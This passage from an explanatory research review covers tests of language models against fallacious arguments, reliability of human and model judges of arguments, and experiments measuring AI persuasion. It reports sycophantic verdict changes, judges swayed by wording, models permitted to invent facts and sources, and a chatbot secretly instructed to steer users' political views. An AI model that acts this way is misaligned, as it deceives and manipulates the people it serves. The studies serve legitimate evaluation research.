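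The assigned role also affected GPT-4 Turbo's awareness, which rose to 60% when it played a "critical" character and fell to 9% for a "submissive" one and 5% for an "insecure" one. The model could evidently spot many more fallacies than it mentioned by default. The low scores may partly reflect accurate role-play, since a submissive person would raise few objections.

Niu and colleagues also scored DeepSeek R1 by a stricter standard, which required it to identify the fallacy, name its type, explain the faulty pattern and state the condition under which it occurs. Awareness in the first reply fell from 36% to 2%. Few people would do all four in conversation either, and a reply can be good without naming the fallacy. "Ten customers aren't enough to judge the whole market", for example, is a good answer to a hasty generalisation.

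A model can also resist a fallacy without pointing it out. GPT-4 Turbo pointed out only 20% of ISFallacy's red herrings, whereas the related GPT-4 withstood 91% of LoFa's. The tests differ in many ways, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising because a red herring about asteroids, for example, gives a model no reason to change its answer about the Earth's crust. The model can ignore the argument without identifying what is wrong with it.

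### Questions that contain the mistake

Sometimes the question itself contains the faulty reasoning. Someone who asks why their laptop's fan is still noisy after they pressed mute is assuming that the button controls every noise the computer makes. *RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 677 questions like this, collected from a Chinese humour forum and translated into English. Models answered them without being warned about the faulty reasoning, and three model judges rated each response from 0 to 4.

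Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, came first with 62 out of 100. Zhai and colleagues compare this with more than 90% for people, but the model's score is an average rating, not a share of correct answers. The judges also often disagreed. For about half of the responses, the average ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were at least two points apart.

To avoid relying on such ratings, the researchers made a second version in which a model chooses the better of two responses. Llama 3.1 70B now came first, with 78% correct, and Claude 3 Haiku dropped to ninth of the 16 models listed. Across all the models, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.91 because both versions separated large models from very small ones, but they were much less consistent in how they ranked the better models. Choosing between responses is also closer to recognizing a mistake when asked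 to, since one of the two options may point it out.

For 342 of the questions, Zhai and colleagues wrote a normal counterpart with as few changes as possible. One original asks whether going for a run is a good way to cool down, since running faster makes more wind. Its counterpart asks about turning on the air conditioning. The three models whose results they show scored higher on the normal questions, so a general inability to answer does not explain their poor results on the originals. The normal questions also lower the score of any model that treats every question as a trick.

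### When a model should change its mind

LoFa has no such safeguard, so a program that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect resistance score. That program would be a poor assistant, because its first answer is sometimes wrong and the user sometimes knows better. Models run this risk too, since DERELAB found that most of those it tested tended to keep conclusions that new information had defeated.

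If a test also includes good arguments against wrong answers, a simple score is the average of two rates, shown here with invented figures.

| | Keeps right answers against bad arguments | Gives up wrong answers for good arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always yields | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Yields at random 30% of the time | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Responds to the quality of the argument | 85% | 75% | 80% |

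Any model that ignores the quality of the argument scores 50%, however stubborn or agreeable it is. A model can do better only by yielding more often to good arguments than to bad ones. In LOGICOM, which included a condition without deliberate fallacies, GPT-4 yielded more often to the deliberately fallacious arguments than to the ordinary ones. But nobody had checked that the ordinary arguments were good, and even a good argument need not win on a contested topic.

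Suitable wrong answers are hard to find. The questions a model gets wrong tend to be ones it has little information about, and it may change its answer for that reason rather than because of the argument. Researchers can avoid this by supplying the starting evidence themselves. For example, they could tell the model that a bakery has been shut on the last thirty Sundays and ask whether it will be open tomorrow, a Sunday. The user then mentions either a poster announcing a special opening or the baker's star sign. The starting evidence is the same in both cases, and only the poster should change the model's answer.

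The two messages would need to match in length, tone and confidence. Otherwise a model could pass by yielding to whichever sounded more sensible. The researchers could also ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. A rumour about a poster should lower the probability the model gives to the bakery being shut, but not so far that it concludes the bakery will be open.

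## Who marks the arguments that models write, and do they mark reasoning or wording?

A fallacy quiz has an answer key, but there is none for an argument that a model writes, so a person, another model or a formula has to mark it. Any of these markers can give high marks for good wording instead of good reasoning.

### Ways of testing argument writing

The cheapest way to mark arguments is with a formula. Ajjour and colleagues score written arguments with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. The eleven models they tested averaged between 0.79 and 0.87, too narrow a range to learn much about any of them. A good argument may also score low because it has little in common with the reference. Three people also rated some of the counterarguments from 1 to 5. Two systems with the same BERTScore (0.791) received 2.3 and 2.7 for argumentativeness, and the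 best system averaged only 2.7 for relevance.

Most other tests rely on a judge. Some give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each mark. In *BriefMe* (2025), a test of legal writing, a model judge rates arguments from 1 ("Ineffective") to 5 ("Exemplary Legal Argument"). Others have the judge compare two texts or score a whole speech. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), two models argue and a third names the winner after weighing clarity, evidence, logical consistency, persuasiveness and conciseness, but the verdict doesn't show which of these decided the debate.

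Researchers can also ask a model to write critical questions about someone else's argument, such as whether a film star who recommends a diet knows anything about nutrition. The marker then has to decide whether each question exposes a weakness in that argument or would fit almost any argument.

### A marking scheme in full

*Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a live debate in which a system argues against a simulated user for up to five turns. The system can search a collection of about 300,000 arguments. The opening claims come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

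Experts marked every reply in a sample of 20 debates by answering four yes-or-no questions, adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. Suppose, for example, that a user says pineapple belongs on pizza, and the system finds and copies this argument from the collection: "Pineapple on pizza is an insult to the Italian origins of pizza." Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)* (2025) gives that argument as a sample from the collection.

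| Criterion | A reply passes if | The pineapple reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It has at least one argument that attacks the user's case or defends the system's own, and at most one of each | Passes with one attack |
| Quality | It follows from the arguments the system retrieved | Passes because it is a copy |
| Relation | It fits the conversation and opposes the user | Passes |
| Manner | It is clear and precise | Passes |

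The reply gets full marks even though its reason for leaving off a topping, that it insults pizza's origins, is weak. The four questions don't cover whether the reasons support the conclusion. "Quality" here means faithfulness to the retrieved text, so a system passes if it copies a bad argument and fails if it produces a better one of its own.

The results show the effect of this choice. The organisers' baseline simply copied the best match from the collection.

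| | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% | 82% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94% | 26% | 74% | 67% | 65% |
| Copying baseline | 35% | 100% | 32% | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41% | 31% | 87% | 9% | 42% |

The baseline opposed the user coherently in only about a third of its replies, yet it beat every system except the top two.

Teams could also enter automatic markers, mostly language models that answered the same four questions. The best had an average F1 of 0.64, while a program that always answered "yes" scored 0.67. The F1 score used here counts only the "yes" answers, which favours a program that never answers "no". But the markers were still poor at the "quality" question. Only 18% of the replies that the top-ranked marker approved had passed it, compared with 24% of all replies, so picking replies at random would have worked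 slightly better.

### Can people keep the three standards apart?

The Touché scheme leaves out cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Wachsmuth and colleagues set out these three standards in a 2017 study and had three people use them to rate arguments. The study used 320 short texts from debate websites, covering 16 issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. The raters agreed that 304 of the texts contained an argument, and they scored each of these from 1 to 3 on the three standards, on the 11 parts that make up the standards, and on overall quality.

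Agreement among the seven raters in a trial was low, at no more than 0.22 for any standard or part on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement. The team then rewrote the instructions and chose three raters for the full study.

| | Alpha for the two raters who agreed most | All three gave the same mark | At least two gave the same mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 40% | 92% |
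| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 42% | 94% |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 41% | 96% |

The last column overstates how well the raters agreed. With three raters and three possible marks, only 6 of the 27 combinations have no majority, so raters who marked at random would still produce one 78% of the time. In one case without a majority, the three raters gave 3, 2 and 1 for effectiveness to a text arguing that plastic bottles pollute the land and should be legal only in emergencies.

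Each rater's own marks for the different standards were much more consistent. The average correlation was 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness, 0.78 between cogency and reasonableness, and 0.75 between effectiveness and reasonableness. Arguments that meet one standard may often meet the others, since sound evidence tends to persuade people and help settle disagreements. But raters may also form one general impression of a text and let it influence every mark, which psychologists call a halo effect.

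Raters may not have treated effectiveness as a separate matter of rhetoric. Their marks for it correlated at 0.73 with their marks for whether the premises were sufficient, which is part of cogency. The correlations with the parts of effectiveness itself were lower: 0.54 for arrangement, 0.48 for credibility, 0.35 for clarity and 0.31 for emotional appeal. The last figure is hard to interpret because most texts got the middle mark for emotional appeal. The raters were also only estimating effectiveness, and nobody measured whether the texts changed anyone's mind.

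One way to test for a halo is to compare one rater's marks for cogency with another rater's marks for effectiveness. A personal liking for a text can't link the two, because they come from different people. Suppose two raters' marks correlate at 0.5 when both are marking cogency, and also when both are marking effectiveness. If cogency and effectiveness always went together, one rater's cogency marks should predict the other's effectiveness marks equally well, at about 0.5. If the figure were only 0.2, the estimated correlation between the standards, after allowing for the raters' unreliability, would be

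0.2 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The 2017 marks are public, so anyone could do this calculation with them, but it would not detect a halo effect that all the raters share. If a smooth style impresses everybody, it will raise one rater's marks for cogency and another's for effectiveness. To detect that, researchers need texts designed to be strong on one standard and weak on the other, such as a tedious recital of good evidence. Raters who can distinguish the standards should give that text a high mark for cogency and a low one for effectiveness.

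### How well do model judges agree with people?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use model judges and check them against people. This check is less informative when the people disagree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people shown the same pair of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time.

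These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks and so is easier to predict than one person's choice. The paper also includes a fairer test, which removes one person from the group and checks how often that person and the model each agree with the rest. The model did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons. So it was good at predicting which argument people would call persuasive, but this doesn't show it could tell which had the better reasoning.

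Models are weaker at judging argument quality. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, the best rankings built from models' pairwise choices correlated with human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation. Ajjour and colleagues found that judging quality was the hardest of the five groups of argumentation skills they tested. GPT-4.1 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.48, and larger models had less of an advantage over smaller ones than on most other skills.

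Debate speeches allow a more reliable comparison, because fifteen people have already rated each of 631 speeches from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), 23 models scored the same speeches, which are about 600 words each. Some models agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. The strongest models also ranked the speeches in much the same order as the human averages.

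Their marks differed, though. Qwen-72B and people both gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average, but Qwen-72B gave speeches generated with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A judge can therefore rank texts much as people do and still be unreliable in assessing how good any one text is.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five model judges rated these above the human experts' speeches, and the paper concludes that models can argue controversial topics more effectively than human experts. But no person rated the new speeches, and the judges had been shown to work only on much older computer-generated text. In the researchers' summary of one judge's explanations, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out for being coherent and clear. Those are virtues in a speech, but a fluent speech with weak reasons could have them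 too, so the single overall mark can't show whether the judges rewarded reasoning or wording.

Agreement among several model judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a message would change a person's mind. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so they probably share habits of judgement that people lack. A panel of them may therefore repeat a shared mistake instead of correcting it.

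### Judges that favour a position or a tone

Some of these habits are unrelated to the text. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) showed models two replies to the same post on Change My View. Only one reply had changed the poster's mind. When asked to pick the more persuasive reply, the models tended to choose whichever came second.

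A judge that always picks the second text would score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the winning reply comes second. Researchers can guard against this by showing every pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same text wins both times. Labruna and colleagues instead had five models, including OpenAI's o3, score each reply separately from 1 to 10. The models picked the winning reply only 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They may still have judged the arguments well, because the better argument doesn't always change a particular person's mind.

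Wording can mislead a judge even when there is a correct answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive phrasing raised the marks model judges gave to wrong solutions to maths problems.

Asking experts to check a judge's marks may not reveal such faults. Legal experts rated the *BriefMe* judge's marks at 4.6 out of 5 for one task and 4.9 for another, higher than they rated any human assessor's marks. The experts found the judge's marks reasonable after seeing them, but they might not have given the same marks themselves.

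### Two advocates and a judge

Courts face a similar problem, because a judge should listen to the lawyers without simply siding with the more skilful one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests models as judges. It uses 15 appeal cases in which the real judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The disagreement suggests that competent lawyers could decide either way, so the study didn't need a correct verdict.

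GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, making 1,200 arguments in all. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided the case. The researchers tested 20 judges, counting the same model with different amounts of reasoning as separate judges.

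Each advocate argued both sides of the cases equally often, so a judge that ignored the arguments should let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from this:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other in *n* trials. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

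Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. For the pair with the largest gap, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful one won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge. Some of this is chance, because the formula counts a difference in either direction. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04, and all the judges scored at least twice that.

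A low score can mean that a judge sticks to its own view of the law or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers reran some trials with the order of the parties reversed. They also had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, and then again with a single argument against its decision. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

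| | Persuadability | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability score but is clearly not the most independent judge. It changed 58% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When given only one side's argument, it usually agreed with that side. Claude and GPT-5.1 also scored low, but their scores are more likely to reflect the models' own views.

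How the opposing argument was presented also affected whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts. It changed 11% of them when the argument was part of the case, and 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. The reasoning and wording were the same, so the extra changes must have come from the conversational setting. Suttle and Lillis attribute them to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

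### Legal content or rhetorical form?

Suttle and Lillis also tested, in three ways, why some advocates did better. A strong advocate might think of a legal point that the other missed, or present the same points more convincingly.

In the main experiment, advocates wrote half their arguments after reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates had been winning by finding better points, giving everyone those points should have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker advocates. Of the 20 judges, 14 were less persuadable when advocates had read the summary, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

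Next, two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each read the summary and argued against a copy of itself that had not. Averaged over four judges, GPT-4o won about 61% of the time with the summary and GPT-5.1 about 54%. The version with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the combinations were independent. But the judges were marking arguments by the same two advocates, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The larger benefit for GPT-4o fits the idea that a weaker advocate misses good points and gains more from being given them.

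Finally, the researchers compared cases from different countries, assuming that models know more about American law than Irish law. They reasoned that if more knowledgeable judges are easier to sway, the legal substance of the arguments must account for some of their effect. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. However, the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of the 40, and with five cases from each country, differences between the individual cases might explain it. The reasoning is also open to question, since a judge that knows the law well might be harder to sway.

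Together, the experiments suggest that legal content had some influence, but Suttle and Lillis say they cannot measure how much it mattered compared with form.

These experiments also don't separate reasoning from wording, because "form" covers everything except which points an advocate makes, including the logical structure that connects them. Suppose two advocates cite the same earlier ruling. One explains why it applies to this case, and the other only mentions it in an elegant sentence. If the judge prefers the first, it has responded to better reasoning, but the experiments would count this as form.

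### What the law graduates preferred

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of the arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The table shows how often each graduate chose each advocate's argument.

| | Graduate 1 | Graduate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
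| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the model judges respond to some features that the graduates didn't consider important.

This inference needs more evidence. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, barely better than chance. Each advocate appeared in 90 pairs, so a figure in the table could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and GPT-4o's rank among the four is uncertain. The tasks also differed, since the graduates predicted which of two arguments for the same side would persuade a judge, while the models decided cases after reading opposing arguments. A better comparison would give experienced judges the same trials as the models.

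The number of points in an argument influenced some of the model judges. The four Qwen judges sided with the advocate who made more separate points in 55% to 59% of trials, compared with only 43% to 45% for the two Gemini 3 Pro judges. More points can reflect thorough reasoning or padding. They are also hard to count. When two research assistants counted the points in 50 of the texts, their counts matched for only one. A model counted the points for the full experiment.

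### Changing the style and the inference separately

To find out whether a judge marks reasoning or wording, researchers need to change one while keeping the other fixed. They could write four versions of each argument.

| | Inference intact | Inference broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "The bakery was shut on the last thirty Sundays, so it will be shut this Sunday." | "The bakery was shut on the last thirty Mondays, so it will be shut this Sunday." |
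| **Polished** | "For thirty Sundays running, the bakery has kept its door firmly locked. This Sunday will be no different." | "For thirty Mondays running, the bakery has kept its door firmly locked. This Sunday will be no different." |

Each column gives the same reason in two styles. Within each row, the style stays the same, but changing one word means the evidence no longer supports the conclusion. All four versions have the same conclusion, so a judge can't choose between them based on whether it agrees with that conclusion.

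The style effect is the average mark for the polished versions minus the average for the plain ones. The reasoning effect is the average for the intact versions minus the average for the broken ones. The table shows invented marks out of 10 from four judges asked to rate cogency.

| | Plain, intact | Polished, intact | Plain, broken | Polished, broken | Style effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
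| Judge A | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Judge B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge D | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Judge A marks only the reasoning and Judge B only the wording. Judge C gives every argument the same mark, so a test that changed only the style could not distinguish it from Judge A. Judge D gives lower marks for a broken inference but higher marks for polish, so a polished bad argument gets the same mark as a plain good one.

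*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes the style half of this test for judges of scientific ideas. It varies features such as length, confidence and storytelling, keeps the research problem and method the same, and measures how much the judge's score changes. None of the studies of argument writing above combines this kind of rewriting with deliberately broken inferences.

Researchers who test only for style could also blame it for errors that have other causes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 students' maths answers that a model judge had misjudged by at least two points. The researchers rewrote the answers in a standard format while keeping the students' logic, but the judge's marks were still off by at least two points for 89% of them. In these cases the judge's main difficulty seems to have been following the students' reasoning.

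The four versions would also show whether people and models can apply the standards separately. Polishing a text may justifiably raise its mark for effectiveness, since style is part of that standard, but it should not change the mark for cogency. If polishing raises both equally, the judge is probably basing both marks on the same general impression.

Writing the versions is hard because a polished rewrite can easily add or hide a reason, and a clumsy plain version may be so unclear that it really does give the reader less to go on. If a model does the rewriting, people need to check the results, since some of the supposedly reasonable arguments that Gemini wrote for Singh and colleagues were doubtful. The break should also be in the inference, not in a fact that a judge could look up or remember. Changing "Sundays" to "Mondays" tests whether the judge has followed the argument, whereas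 "The bakery is on the Moon" would test general knowledge.

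## How is a model's power to persuade people measured, and how great is it?

Researchers measure a model's power to persuade by asking people for their opinion, letting the model argue with them and then asking again. A judge who compares two arguments can only guess which one would change more minds.

### The standard experiment

The effect is the average shift in the persuasion group minus the average shift in a control group. To test the claim "Bus travel should be free", for example, researchers randomly assign participants to talk either to a model that argues for free buses or, in the control group, to one that chats about something unrelated, such as gardening.

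The way researchers choose participants can make ratings change even when nobody argues, through an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose researchers want to test persuasion on opponents of free buses, so they recruit only people who rate the idea below 40 out of 100. Some of these people are firmly opposed, but others usually answer about 45 and happened to answer lower that day, so their next rating will probably be higher whatever they hear.

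| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about buses | 25 | 41 | +16 |
| Talked about gardening | 25 | 33 | +8 |

Without the control group, the model would appear to have moved people by 16 points, twice its real effect of 8. The error can also go the other way in a study that lasts several weeks. A scandal at the bus company might lower the control group's ratings by 10 points and the persuasion group's by only 4. The model would then seem to have reduced support for free buses, although it had left support 6 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

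Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If participants could choose a conversation, those who chose the one about buses might be more curious about the subject and easier to persuade.

Even with a good control group, some of the measured effect may be politeness. People who have just heard ten minutes of arguments for free buses can guess which answer the researchers hope for, unlike a control group that talked about gardening. Researchers can check for this by asking again months later, or by measuring something that costs the participants money.

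### From a single text to a conversation

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early study based on single texts. People and Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, on subjects such as the ethics of space exploration, on which few people have firm views. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again.

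The human writers were the most persuasive, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was not statistically significant. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point. The most effective of the four sets of instructions given to the models let them invent facts and sources.

As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's ratings hardly changed. This was a weak control, because people have little reason to waver about the freezing point of water but might still waver about space ethics. The comparison between Claude and the human writers doesn't depend on this control, since any drift in ratings would affect both sets of readers equally.

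*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) suggests that making models larger will not make their single messages much more persuasive. This is compatible with the trend Anthropic found across generations of Claude, because those generations differed in more than size.

In a conversation, the person being persuaded can object and the persuader can answer that objection. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single message. But conversations are harder to study. No two participants read the same words, so the result applies to a persuader with certain instructions and not to any one argument. Participants can also leave early, and if more leave one group than another, the groups are no longer comparable.

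How much a model persuades people also depends on how they behave in the conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described a chatbot's opinions as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

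### Seven studies and no clear winner

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined experiments that compared models directly with people. Only seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results.

To compare results from different rating scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, with a small correction for small samples. The combined result was 0.02 in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so the models were about as persuasive as the people, on average. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, 0.02 would be half a point.

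The individual results varied a lot, and chance could explain only about a quarter of the variation. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic, and the use of a single text or a conversation explained the differences. None of these factors had a significant effect by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Results were more favourable to the models in conversations.

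That 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and the 12 results cover only seven combinations of model family, format and topic, so it would fit almost any results closely. Only the GPT-4 family appeared in both formats, and all its conversations were about politics while all its single texts were about health. The formula also implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 ones after adjustment, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the formula may be overfitted, meaning that it matches chance patterns in a small sample.

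Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers have since tested stronger models against much stronger human opponents.

### Chatbots against debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, each persuadee rated a position on British policy and then discussed it by text for up to ten turns, typically over 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

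The human persuaders were random crowd workers, crowd workers who had won their places in a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters, and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and the other groups had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

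The four best persuaders in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned £15 per conversation, multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's, so someone half as effective as the AI would earn £7.50. The canvassers instead earned £140 an hour.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 points |
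| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the positions a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 paid hours of research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| Six AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

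The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A 13-point shift is large for a 14-minute conversation, but it rarely turns an opponent into a strong supporter. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

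No individual clearly beat the AI either. The best debater's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. Because each estimate was based on only about 13 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues pulled the estimates towards each group's average, which can hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

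### The effect of a speed limit

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

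The restriction removed about 30% of the AI's effect without making the models any worse at reasoning, so the shift in people's ratings does not measure a persuader's reasoning ability alone.

It's less clear which part of the restriction mattered. The restricted AI wrote fewer words, made people wait and used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People also found it more human. Tomaino's results suggest that people argue back more when they think their partner is a person, which could explain some of the loss of persuasiveness.

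The experiment's rules also slowed the human persuaders. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the humans couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better, as might someone speaking aloud or someone the persuadee already knows and trusts.

### A pound for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Each persuadee received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

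People gave about 7p more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and about 21p more after talking to Claude. The three-to-one ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is much better established, at 14.7p with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. Claude raised more partly because more people gave and partly because donors gave larger amounts.

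A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a rating because it costs the donor money. But people were donating from a small windfall they had just received, so the result doesn't show that Claude could persuade them to set up a monthly payment.

### How much is left after several months?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the persuadees again. The 2,782 people who returned from the first three experiments had had their conversations 5 to 10 months earlier.

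| | Straight after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect was still statistically significant, but the humans' was not. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could have been real changes of mind that faded, or partly politeness.

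### Eight weeks of passing remarks

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to hear an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when a chatbot covertly makes arguments during ordinary use.

They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

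- **Hidden persuasion:** The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
- **Open persuasion:** The chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks. In the final survey, a different chatbot then openly argued against the user's view in a single conversation.
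- **Control:** The chatbot behaved normally, and the final conversation was about an unrelated subject.

The researchers reported the effects in standard deviations, and the table also shows them converted to the scale from 0 to 100. The original answers ran from 1 to 5, so a shift of 0.49 covers about 12% of the four-point range.

| | Standard deviations | Points from 1 to 5 | Points from 0 to 100 |
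|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | About 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | About 12 |

The open conversation worked about as well as the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so weak models can't explain why hidden persuasion did poorly. The effect of hidden persuasion was only just distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved 21 people in 100 towards the side it argued, while the hidden campaign moved about 1 in 100, which could easily be chance.

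### Why was the hidden campaign so weak?

Many people never received the message. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested money-related topics on the home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of basic income.

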